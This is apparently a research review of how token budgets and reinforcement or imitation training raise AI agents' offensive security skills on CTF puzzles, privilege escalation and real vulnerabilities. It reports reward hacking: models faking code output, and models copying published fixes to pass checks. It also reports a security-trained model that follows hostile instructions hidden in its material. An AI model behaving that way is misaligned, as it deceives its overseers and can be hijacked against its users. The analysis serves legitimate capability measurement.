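The 60% applies only to the past year's models, whose horizon was already doubling every two to three months under the old cap, so dividing the published 4.7 months by 1.6 would not give the true rate. The drop from 4.7 months (about 143 days) to 40–50 days comes from using more recent models and a bigger budget. Each change cuts the doubling time by a factor of about 1.8.

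We would expect the steeper trend if older models had little use for the extra tokens. The gap between 2 and 14 hours is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. If the horizon at 50 million tokens doubles 1.6 times for every doubling at 2.5 million, the gap took about 4.7 doublings at the smaller budget to develop, or roughly a year at 80 days each. Extending both trends backward implies that the larger budget would have added nothing for the best models of a year earlier. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on straight lines through a handful of models, but AISI and Irregular did find smaller gains in older models. A fixed correction for the budget won't work, because the factor grows as models improve.

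Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect with different tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. Because Lyptus uses a 50% success rate, its horizons can't be compared directly with AISI's, though their growth between token budgets can.

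### How many tokens does a longer task need?

AISI explains these results by the relationship described earlier, that tasks which take people longer also raise the minimum number of tokens any agent needs. It found this relationship on 78 CTF tasks with 11 models and on 211 of METR's software engineering tasks with 20 models, and describes it as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7–1.0. For example, AISI says that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour needs millions, and one that takes a week needs billions.

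A power law says that one quantity grows as another raised to a fixed exponent, and AISI does not say which quantity is which. Its chart plots tokens against human time, which suggests

N = c × Hᵇ

where N is the number of tokens, H is the human time, b is the exponent and c is a constant. The examples don't fit this formula. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with b between 0.7 and 1.0 the number of tokens should grow by a factor of 18 to 60. If a one-minute task cost 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would cost at most 300,000. Getting from thousands to millions, a factor of about 1,000, would take an exponent of about 1.7.

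The examples fit better if human time is the quantity that grows as a power of tokens:

H = c × Nᵇ

With b = 0.7, a task 60 times as long needs about 350 times as many tokens, so if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task takes about 1.7 million. A 40-hour working week would need about 340 million tokens, and a 168-hour calendar week about 2.6 billion. This works only when b is near the bottom of the stated range. If b is 1.0, both formulas make tokens proportional to time, which does not match the examples.

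We can use the time horizons as a rough check. If a horizon grows as the token budget raised to the power b, two measurements are enough to calculate b, which is the logarithm of the horizon's growth factor divided by the logarithm of the budget's growth factor.

| Model | Success rate | Horizon at smaller budget | Horizon at larger budget | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models (AISI) | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million | 14 hours at 50 million | 0.65 |
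| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million | 4 hours at 50 million | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus Research) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 0.76 |

All three values are close to 0.7, which supports the formula in which human time is a power of tokens. The check isn't exact, because a horizon depends on how reliably a model succeeds within a budget, while AISI's power law describes the fewest tokens any model used to succeed.

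The token budget for a test depends on the direction of this relationship. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs only five times as many tokens. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, the same task needs about 27 times as many, and the agent needs more tokens per hour of human work as tasks get longer. Even then, long attacks might not cost much. At the price AISI gives for Opus runs on The Last Ones, a billion tokens would cost about $850, far less than a week of an expert's time.

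Individual tasks can be far from the trend. GPT-5.5 used no more than 2.5 million tokens to solve some tasks that take experts over eight hours, which is at most about 300,000 tokens per hour of expert time. The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, took at least 1.5 million tokens per hour, if 30 million is the minimum needed to complete it. AISI says that the variation around the trend is significant and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

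Selection bias probably also affects the trend for long tasks. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its token cap, so successes that would have needed more tokens are missing. This would make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they really do. The bias should be worst for tasks that take people several days, which are also the tasks for which evaluators most need a way to estimate the right token limit.

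## How is a model trained with reinforcement learning on security tasks?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas a larger token budget does not. Training repeats the same steps many times. The trainer picks a task and resets its environment, for example a container running a vulnerable website. The model attempts the task several times from the same starting point, and a program checks each attempt and gives it a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text in the better attempts more likely and the text in the worse ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted weights, so the model learns from attempts close to its current behaviour.

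Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) ran this loop on a small scale in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on a single GPU. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of four cryptography puzzles and could run Python code up to four times per attempt. Over 250 rounds, it made about 8,000 attempts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which a trillion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts per round. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Security tasks made up 4% of the tasks, which comes to about 1,000 attempts per round.

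An attempt's transcript contains both the model's text and the output of its commands. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the command output out of the update so that the model learns which commands to issue, not how to imitate a terminal. It applies a single score to everything the model wrote in the attempt, so if the model captured the flag after ten useless commands, the update makes those commands more likely too. This should mostly even out over many attempts, since useless commands also appear in failed attempts. Xiaomi handles the clearest cases directly by giving no credit for malformed tool calls in successful attempts.

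### How GRPO scores an attempt

A reward means little by itself, because a score that is poor on an easy task may be excellent on a hard one. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, uses the average of the group instead. As *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) points out, this removes the need for a critic and makes training more efficient. Each attempt i gets an advantage

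Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Muzsai and colleagues award points as follows, and an attempt can earn all four.

| What the attempt does | Points |
|---|---|
| Submits the correct flag | 1.0 |
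| Runs code without an error | 0.5 |
| Makes a valid tool call | 0.2 |
| Gives its answer in the required format | 0.1 |

Suppose all eight attempts at a puzzle make a valid tool call, run their code and format the answer correctly, but only two find the flag. Those two each receive a reward of 1.8, and the other six each receive 0.8. The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

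The points for format, tool call and running code make no difference here, because every attempt earned them. A reward of 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise would give the same advantages. If only one attempt had found the flag, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. For each token, the training maximises

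min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token from a successful attempt gains from becoming more likely until its probability has risen by 20%. After that the value stays flat, so the algorithm has no reason to push further. For a token from a failed attempt, the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%.

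The limit matters because a few attempts provide little evidence, and they become less informative as the weights move away from those that produced them. Large training runs often have to use slightly outdated attempts because waiting for the slowest ones would leave hardware idle. Xiaomi accepts such attempts but starts with much wider limits, ignoring a token only if its probability has fallen below a fifth of its original value or risen above five times that value. Its engineers then adjust the limits during training if the model's output becomes too uniform or too random.

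### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when a task is too easy as well as when it is too hard. For a pass-or-fail reward, a group of G attempts teaches something only if it contains at least one success and one failure. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of that is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

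| Success rate per attempt | Groups that teach something, 8 attempts | Groups that teach something, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Reward is sparse when the model rarely solves a task. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so provide no training signal. Xiaomi discards groups in which all attempts passed or all failed so that they don't dilute the update, but it still spends compute generating them.

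One remedy is to choose tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Muzsai and colleagues trained only on their easy puzzles after finding that harder ones damaged the training. Trainers can also use a curriculum, starting with easier conditions and making them harder later. In one run, Muzsai and colleagues gave the model hints for the first 130 rounds and none for the remaining 121.

Hints raise the success rate, but a model may come to rely on them. In the same study, the model that never had hints was more consistent on new puzzles of the same kind, while the models given hints did better on an outside benchmark. With only one run of each type, it's hard to know how much of this was chance.

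Another remedy is to train the model by imitation first. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for Linux privilege escalation, in which an agent starts with an ordinary user account and must gain full control of the machine. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally.

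The model also learns little from a group of attempts that all follow the same plan, since they tend to succeed or fail together. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each of eight attempts a different starting assumption. One attempt might assume that the program makes a mistake when reading files, and another that it uses memory after releasing it.

Du and colleagues use tasks from CyberGym, where a single attempt can take minutes and use millions of tokens, so training on whole attempts would require a great deal of compute. They instead train a planner that writes a strategy of at most 2,000 tokens. A separate agent, whose weights stay fixed, carries out the strategy, and the planner receives the reward. The update then takes much less compute, but the reward is noisier because a good plan can fail when the agent executes it badly.

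### Partial rewards and shortcuts

Partial rewards are the most obvious way to address sparse rewards because they allow failed attempts to receive different scores. However, the model can earn partial rewards without getting closer to a solution.

The reward table above shows how this can happen. Suppose no attempt at a hard puzzle finds the flag, but four run their code without an error and earn 0.8, while the other four produce errors and earn 0.3. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would have been the same if four attempts had found the flag and the other four had all earned the same lower reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes running code without an error as valuable, within that group, as solving the puzzle.

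Muzsai and colleagues found that on hard puzzles, the model earned points for format and syntax but stopped working towards the flag. Even on easy puzzles, it learned to earn those points first. Its ability to run code improved mostly within the first 30 rounds and its answer format within the first 50, while the share of solved puzzles rose slowly over the whole run. The model also often wrote working code and then made up the output instead of running it. The researchers added penalties for made-up output and for guessing a flag before doing any work.

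Kong and colleagues give a reward of 1.0 for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that runs successfully, and add up the rewards over the attempt. They subtract 0.1 for each malformed or failed command and 0.2 if the attempt ends with a wrong flag. An attempt that successfully ran 15 harmless commands and never submitted a flag would earn 1.5, more than the 1.3 for an attempt that captured the flag on its fourth command. Whether the model could exploit this depends on how many commands the training allowed.

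Normann and colleagues rule this out by rewarding every success more than any failure. An attempt gets +1 if it gains full control and −1 otherwise. A successful attempt can also earn a speed bonus of up to 0.1. Making an invalid tool call subtracts 0.05, at most once. A success therefore earns at least 0.95, while a failure earns at most −1.

Rewarding every success more than any failure isn't enough by itself. Muzsai and colleagues' table does this, with a correct flag worth at least 1.0 and a failure at most 0.8, but when every attempt in a group fails, only the partial points distinguish the attempts. Normann and colleagues add a second protection by not dividing by the standard deviation, so if all the attempts in a group fail and some include an invalid tool call, the advantages differ by only 0.05.

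They also tested rewards that favour speed, comparing four versions: success alone, success plus a bonus for using fewer rounds, success plus a bonus for taking less time, and success plus both. The best checkpoints solved 87–90% of new scenarios similar to those used in training within 20 rounds. By the end of training, however, the version with only the round bonus had fallen to 75%, compared with 83% for success alone and 87% for the time bonus. Models with the round bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work.

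An 8-point drop could be chance with 100 test runs per checkpoint, although adding the round bonus to the time bonus also lowered the result by 8 points. Another weakness is that the round bonus was worth up to 1 point of reward and the time bonus only up to 0.1, so a smaller round bonus might have done no harm.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that defend simulated networks. Frequent, detailed rewards tended to bias the agents, while rewards tied only to the goal produced better defences, provided the agents encountered those rewards often enough during training. Partial rewards therefore seem safest when they measure real progress. Du and colleagues can partly measure such progress because CyberGym reports on each submitted input and their milestone scale ends with a verified reproduction of the flaw. Normann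 and colleagues could not reliably check intermediate progress across all their types of weakness, so they rewarded only the outcome.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning depend mainly on reward design, more than on model size or the source of the demonstrations. Normann and colleagues' results don't fit this very well. The peak results with their four rewards were within 3 points of each other, whereas six ways of preparing the demonstrations gave success rates from 51% to 73% before reinforcement learning began. They used only the best of the six for reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how much of that gap it would have closed.

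### Methods that only imitate

Papers on this subject often group reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a different method that also uses an automatic check. A developer collects many attempts, discards the failures and trains a model to reproduce the rest. Zhuo and colleagues did this with CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 CTF challenges. Two large models produced 1,006 successful attempts on 274 of the challenges. To keep easy challenges from dominating, the researchers kept at most two attempts per challenge and trained smaller models on the remaining 486.

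In the earlier example with two successes and six failures, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would train the model only on the two successes, while reinforcement learning would also make the six failures less likely. More importantly, the examples in CTF-Dojo came from other models and stayed the same throughout training. If the trained model makes a mistake those models never made, it has no example of how to recover. Zhuo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a natural next step. Imitation is much simpler, though, and can work with very few examples.

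The data for imitation can come from a simulated terminal instead of a real one. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 write-ups, in which CTF players explain how they solved a challenge. One language model played the contestant and another played the terminal, making up a plausible response to each command. The terminal model could see the write-up and the flag, and gave small hints when the contestant got stuck. Filtering left 9,464 transcripts for training.

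Cyber-Zero avoids having to rebuild challenges whose servers no longer exist, but its check on attempts is weaker. Its filters require the model playing the contestant to recover the right flag, but that flag comes from a model that simulates the terminal and has already been given the flag, so recovering it doesn't establish that the commands would have worked on a real machine. This weakness seems to matter, because training on 486 real attempts from CTF-Dojo produced models nearly as good as Cyber-Zero's with about a twentieth of the examples.

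Kong and colleagues' work is harder to classify because their first stage, which they call offline reinforcement learning, uses GRPO but the model doesn't run any commands. Instead, it proposes the next step of an expert's recorded attack and gets a higher reward the more closely its command matches the expert's. A different command that would have worked just as well gets a lower reward, so the model is still learning to imitate the expert. In their second stage, the model tries commands on InterCode-CTF and sees the results, which is reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

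Many projects combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which makes it easy to credit reinforcement learning with gains that came from imitation. In Normann and colleagues' model, and in a small model that Xiaomi released for other researchers, most of the improvement on security tasks came from imitation.

How the teacher obtained its successes also matters. In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models write-ups as hints, which raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217, and removed the hints before training. Normann and colleagues found that a teacher with access to the solution succeeded more often but produced a weaker student. When the full reasoning was kept, that student solved 65.2% of new scenarios, compared with 73.2% for the student of a teacher without the solution. A teacher that knows the answer can take steps that the student has no way to work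 out. Hints are therefore most useful when a teacher would otherwise produce too few successes.

### Where the tasks come from

Reinforcement learning requires many tasks, and the easiest way to get them is to generate them with a program. Muzsai and colleagues used a program that picked one of 50 types of cryptographic weakness, chose random keys and a random flag, and encrypted the flag. A language model added a short story to each puzzle. This produced 5,000 training puzzles, each with a known answer.

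Normann and colleagues use ten generators that plant a weakness in a Linux system and vary details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. The agent proves success by reading a random secret from a file that only the administrator can open. They also keep every specific value in their final benchmark out of the training tasks, so the model can't succeed by remembering a password or path. However, the generators vary only the details their designers thought to include. With all four rewards, success on new scenarios eventually fell while success on the training scenarios stayed high, which suggests that the model was learning patterns specific to the generators.

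CTF archives offer more variety, since people designed each challenge separately, but the files often come without a working system to attack. Setting one up by hand can take an expert an hour. In CTF-Dojo, a language model writes the configuration files for a container in about half a second, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed automatic checks in three separate runs. Zhuo and colleagues also change port numbers, file paths and, where possible, the flag between attempts. With four attempts per challenge, this raised the number of challenges one model solved from 169 to 211. Part of the gain may have come from repairing faulty set-ups, because a new configuration sometimes works where the old one did not.

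In 2026, developers began to build training environments from real vulnerabilities on a larger scale. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from public vulnerability records, which usually contain little more than a description and some links. A team of AI agents finds the software, builds a container, and writes a repair and two sets of tests. The security tests must fail before the repair and pass afterwards, while the other tests must pass both times to show that the program still works. The agent that builds the container cannot see the tests, so it cannot fake the expected results.

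Luo and colleagues' process takes 48 minutes on average to build one environment, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. They used it to build over 1,000 training environments in which the task is to repair a security flaw. The tests could provide a verifiable reward, but so far they have used the environments only for imitation learning. When they applied the same process to 454 recent vulnerabilities, 66.2% of the resulting environments passed a manual inspection, so an unchecked training set may well contain faulty tasks.

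Xiaomi uses reinforcement learning on real vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software and has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The model has to produce an input that triggers a particular bug. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so rewarding any crash would teach the model to find the easiest one.

Xiaomi argues that CyberGym's check, which compares the old and repaired versions of the program, is too unreliable for training. If the repair was incomplete, the check rejects a correct input, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. Xiaomi's check instead compares the crash report with the original one and requires the same type of flaw in the same function. This needs only simple text matching, so it takes little compute and always gives the same answer.

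The task description comes from the same crash report and tells the model the type of flaw and the function involved. This makes the reward fair, but it means the model mostly practises reaching a known flaw rather than finding an unknown one. Xiaomi has released about 1,000 of these environments.

A correct check can still reward the wrong behaviour if the environment contains a shortcut. In Xiaomi's programming tasks, models downloaded newer versions of the software and copied the published fix. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had a separate agent search the environments for more shortcuts. The agent searched again after each round of repairs until it could find none. During training, graders gave zero reward to any attempt they confirmed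 as reward hacking, and such attempts stayed below 2% of the total.

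## What did reinforcement learning achieve on puzzles and penetration tests?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved small models on new tasks of the kinds they trained on. The gains on other kinds of security task are smaller and less certain. On the public CTF benchmarks, the largest gains came from imitation learning, although papers often group those studies with reinforcement learning.

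Each study uses its own scaffold and limits, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing a model before and after training. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15% of Cybench when Kong and colleagues gave it three attempts of up to 15 turns at each task, but 30% when Zhuo and colleagues gave it a single attempt of up to 40 turns in the scaffold for CTF-Dojo.

### New tasks of a familiar kind

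Normann and colleagues separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning most clearly. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, for Linux privilege escalation. They tested it on 12 scenarios, running each ten times with a limit of 20 rounds per run. Ten of the scenarios contain the same kinds of weakness as the training machines, but with different programs, passwords and file paths.

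| Model | Successful runs out of 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 49 | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 95 | 79.2% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 112 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 120 | 100% |

Imitation added 38 percentage points and reinforcement learning another 14. Reinforcement learning still improved reliability a lot, removing 17 of the 25 remaining failures. Eleven of those 17 came from two scenarios. In one, the model had tested too few passwords, and in the other it had often run out of rounds partway through a multi-step attack. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in all ten runs of each.

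The trained model succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude. After training, which cost about $121, each success cost about a fifth of a cent, 83 times less than with Claude. The test's main weakness is that its 120 runs covered only 12 scenarios, which provides much less evidence than 120 different tasks would.

Muzsai and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a separate imitation stage. They tested their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 puzzles from Random-Crypto, the generator that also produced the training puzzles. The test puzzles had new keys and flags but drew on the same 50 types of cryptographic weakness. In the results table, pass@8 rose from 0.10 to 0.88 for the model trained without hints, and to 0.90 for the models trained with hints throughout or only at the start. With the same tools, GPT-4.1 scored 0.34 and o3 0.92.

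The size of this gain is unclear because the 0.10 baseline is the untrained model's score on all 50 puzzles, while the paper describes the trained models' scores as results on the easy puzzles only. The introduction gives a baseline of 0.35, which may be the untrained model's score on easy puzzles. If so, training raised the score by about 0.55 rather than 0.80.

The training records make the higher baseline more plausible for easy puzzles. Early in training, about 10% of attempts at easy puzzles succeeded. With eight attempts at each puzzle, the model should have solved clearly more than 10% of them, unless it kept solving the same few. However, only 16 to 18 of the 50 test puzzles are easy, and no whole number of successes out of 16, 17 or 18 rounds to 0.90. The trained models may therefore have been tested on the full test set or on a separate set of easy puzzles.

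The trained models were also less reliable than Pass@8 suggests. Muzsai and colleagues report the share of puzzles that a model solves in at least five of eight attempts, which rose from 0.02 to 0.24 without hints and to 0.14 with them. The most consistent model therefore failed at least half its attempts on about three-quarters of the puzzles, though it could solve most of them at least once.

### Tasks unlike the training

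Normann and colleagues deliberately left one kind of weakness out of the training. In the scenario that tests it, an ordinary user has access to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, and can use it to take over the machine. The model never succeeded in this scenario after imitation training, and it succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs after reinforcement learning. The other 8 runs were the only failures left in the whole test.

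In each failed run, the model found that it had access to Docker. It usually gained full control inside a container but never got from there to the host machine. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no special training for the task, succeeded in all ten runs. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model started with too little knowledge of Docker, which would explain why training on other weaknesses helped so little.

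Muzsai and colleagues tested how well the training transferred to 120 picoCTF puzzles, which include web, forensics and reverse-engineering tasks as well as cryptography. The models trained with hints or a curriculum reached a pass@8 of 0.18. The table lists their improvement as 0.11, which implies a baseline of 0.07, although the text gives 0.10. The model trained without hints improved by only 0.01.

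The agent may have had little room to improve on its pass@8 of 0.18, because 95 of the 120 puzzles come with files, such as compiled programs, network recordings or images, that it could not yet process efficiently. The other 25 puzzles make up about 21% of the test, and a pass@8 of 0.18 corresponds to about 22 solved puzzles. If most of the solved puzzles were among those 25, the trained agent was close to the best score its tools allowed. The low score is therefore weak evidence that its skills failed to transfer.

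The third test had 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, each with four to eight options. The curriculum model's pass@8 rose by 0.15, to 0.19, while the other two models stayed at 0.03 and 0.04. Muzsai and colleagues interpret the curriculum result as evidence of transferable problem-solving. But if each question has one right option, random guessing should be right at least once in eight attempts on well over half the questions. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. The curriculum model may have learned to answer more questions in the expected form without knowing more cryptography.

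Kong and colleagues' Pentest-R1 is a more demanding test of transfer because the benchmarks are harder than the training puzzles. Training started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The first stage, which resembles imitation, used about 14,000 steps from more than 500 expert walkthroughs. The second used live practice on InterCode-CTF puzzles.

Kong and colleagues tested on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks ranging from basic exercises to known vulnerabilities in real software. They count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

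| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved, out of 33 | Cybench tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary imitation of the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Second stage only | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

The improvement on AutoPenBench, from one task to eight, is probably real, but the three extra tasks on Cybench could easily be chance. The second stage alone added two tasks on one benchmark and one on the other. It seems to have helped more after the first stage, when it added five tasks on AutoPenBench, but each row in the table appears to come from a single training run.

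The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the untrained one, so it did not succeed just by working longer. However, the training and test material may overlap, because some of the walkthroughs came from Hack The Box, a practice platform that also ran one of the four competitions behind Cybench. Kong and colleagues do not describe checking for shared material.

Ordinary imitation added nothing in Kong and colleagues' study but produced most of the gain in Normann and colleagues' study. The training examples may explain the difference. Normann and colleagues used another model's complete attempts, including its reasoning and its recovery from mistakes. Kong and colleagues used commands published by human experts and had a language model make up the thought behind each one. Edited walkthroughs also tend to leave out mistakes, so a model that imitates them has few examples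 of how to recover.

### Larger gains from imitation

CTF-Dojo (Zhuo et al.) and Cyber-Zero (Zhuo et al.) are easy to compare because they start from the same Qwen3 models and use the same three benchmarks. CTF-Dojo trained on 486 successful attempts at real challenges, while Cyber-Zero used 9,464 synthetic transcripts. Neither used reinforcement learning. The table gives single-attempt results for the largest model (32 billion parameters), again converted into numbers of tasks.

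| Model | InterCode-CTF, out of 91 | NYU CTF Bench, out of 192 | Cybench, out of 40 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 60 | 9 | 2 | 22.0% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 31.9% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 33.4% |

CTF-Dojo improved the overall score by 9.9 percentage points, and Cyber-Zero improved it by 11.4. Half of the 32 extra tasks that the CTF-Dojo model solved were high-school puzzles from InterCode-CTF. The model still failed on almost 90% of the university-level tasks in NYU CTF Bench. The smaller models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, each gained only 5.6 points from CTF-Dojo.

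These gains carried over to challenges outside the training data. Zhuo and colleagues removed three CTF-Dojo challenges that also appeared in the tests, and for Cyber-Zero they excluded write-ups from the competitions the tests cover. But the training and test tasks are all CTF puzzles from similar competitions, so the results are evidence of transfer between puzzle collections and much weaker evidence about real systems.

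Variety in the training tasks seems to help. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its score of 60.4% before this training. When trained on all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. Using three transcripts per challenge instead of one also helped, raising the model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%. Variety helped less on Cybench, where the tasks are harder.

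The CTF-Dojo model scored 31.9% overall, higher than the two larger models that had supplied its training examples, DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). This was possible because it trained only on their successful attempts, some of which they had made with the help of hints.

Imitation has also produced a higher score on AutoPenBench than Pentest-R1's 24.2%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 1,000 walkthroughs completed 72.72% of the benchmark, more than double the model's score before that training. This result makes it hard to argue that penetration testing requires reinforcement learning. It does not show that imitation is the better method, because Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Pentest-R1 and probably ran in a different scaffold.

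A more recent model uses a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CT0*, describes a 4-billion-parameter security model from the company Alias Robotics. The training method is on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own response to a security task and a larger teacher model rates every token. At each position, the training compares the probabilities that the two models give to the possible next tokens, and it minimises

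Σᵥ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own behaviour, including its typical mistakes. But the feedback measures only agreement with the teacher and includes no reward for finding a flag, so training doesn't discourage mistakes that the teacher would also make. CT0's results are therefore evidence for distillation, and they can't show what reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward would have added.

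The trained model solved 36 of 171 Cybench subtasks (21.1%), while its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 13 (7.6%). Mayoral-Vilches excluded Cybench tasks from the training data. The 13.5-point gain looks too large to be noise, since repeated tests of two nearly identical versions of the model differed by 2.3 points on average.

These percentages aren't comparable with the usual Cybench scores. A subtask is one step of a puzzle, and the agent learns the correct answer to each step before starting the next. It has one attempt and at most five rounds per subtask. These limits can lower a strong model's score. Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2% of the subtasks under the same basic conditions, although the best recent models solve nearly all of Cybench when they have more time.

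The security training also made the CT0 model worse at some other tasks. In one test, the model must do a legitimate job while ignoring hostile instructions hidden in the material. The base model completed all 165 jobs and made no unwanted tool requests, while the trained model completed 136 and made 29 such requests. Learning to act readily on whatever it finds may make a model better at attacking systems but also easier to hijack.

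### Real vulnerabilities

By 2026, developers were also using reinforcement learning on flaws from real software, but they have published few results that isolate its effect. Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models to reproduce known bugs from open-source projects, and reports that their scores on MiMo Cyber Bench, its own security test, rose steadily during training.

That rise could have several causes. The training covered programming, office work and visual design as well as security. In the same run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Better programming and debugging would probably also help the model reproduce bugs. Measuring how much the security tasks contributed would require a second run without them, which would be expensive at this scale.

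Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, also used public vulnerability records, but they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate cleaned-up examples of exploits. The quality of its exploits improved by more than 42.5%. A language model scored them on eight criteria without running them, so an exploit that looks convincing but does not work could score well. The improvement is therefore much weaker evidence than a captured flag or a reproduced crash.

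### Better hacking, or better use of the scaffold?

A model that has the knowledge to solve a puzzle can still fail because it writes a malformed command or puts the flag in the wrong format. Training can fix such mistakes quickly, raising the score even if the model's security knowledge hasn't improved. This helps people who use the agent, but a better prompt or a scaffold that tolerates these mistakes might achieve the same thing.

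Over the whole of Muzsai and colleagues' training run, the share of puzzles solved rose from 10% to 30%. The share of attempts whose code ran without an error rose from about 39% to 56%, and the share with a correctly formatted answer rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. The share of tool calls that were valid stayed at around 95%.

The first two changes could explain almost all of that threefold increase. Suppose that an attempt can succeed only if its code runs and its answer has the right format, and that these two conditions are independent. The share of attempts meeting both would then have risen from about 16% (0.39 × 0.40) to about 45% (0.56 × 0.80), a factor of 2.9.

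Code and format improved mostly within the first 50 rounds, but the share of solved puzzles kept rising through all 250. Better formatting probably explains much of the early gain, but the later gain must have come from something else, such as choosing the right method for each cipher.

Cyber-Zero reports a clearer case of a gain that came mostly from learning to follow instructions. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model trained for software engineering, solved none of the CTF tasks before security training because it failed to follow basic instructions. After training, it solved 16.7%. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size went from 10.8% to 16.8%, so about two-thirds of SWE-agent-LM-7B's gain probably came from recovering abilities that the Qwen2.5 model had before security training.

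The 32-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern. The engineering model's score rose from 12.7% to 26.3%, and the ordinary model's from 23.2% to 27.9%. The engineering models' low starting scores also suggest that training an agent for one kind of technical work can make it worse at another. Xiaomi avoids some of this risk by training on many kinds of task at once.

The choice of prompt can also change how large a gain appears. Normann and colleagues repeated their test with three prompts, and the untrained model's success rate ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%, while the fully trained model's stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. The total gain was therefore less than 50 percentage points with the most detailed prompt and more than 66 with the shortest. The smaller gain is still large, and it is the fairer measure because the untrained model did best with that prompt.

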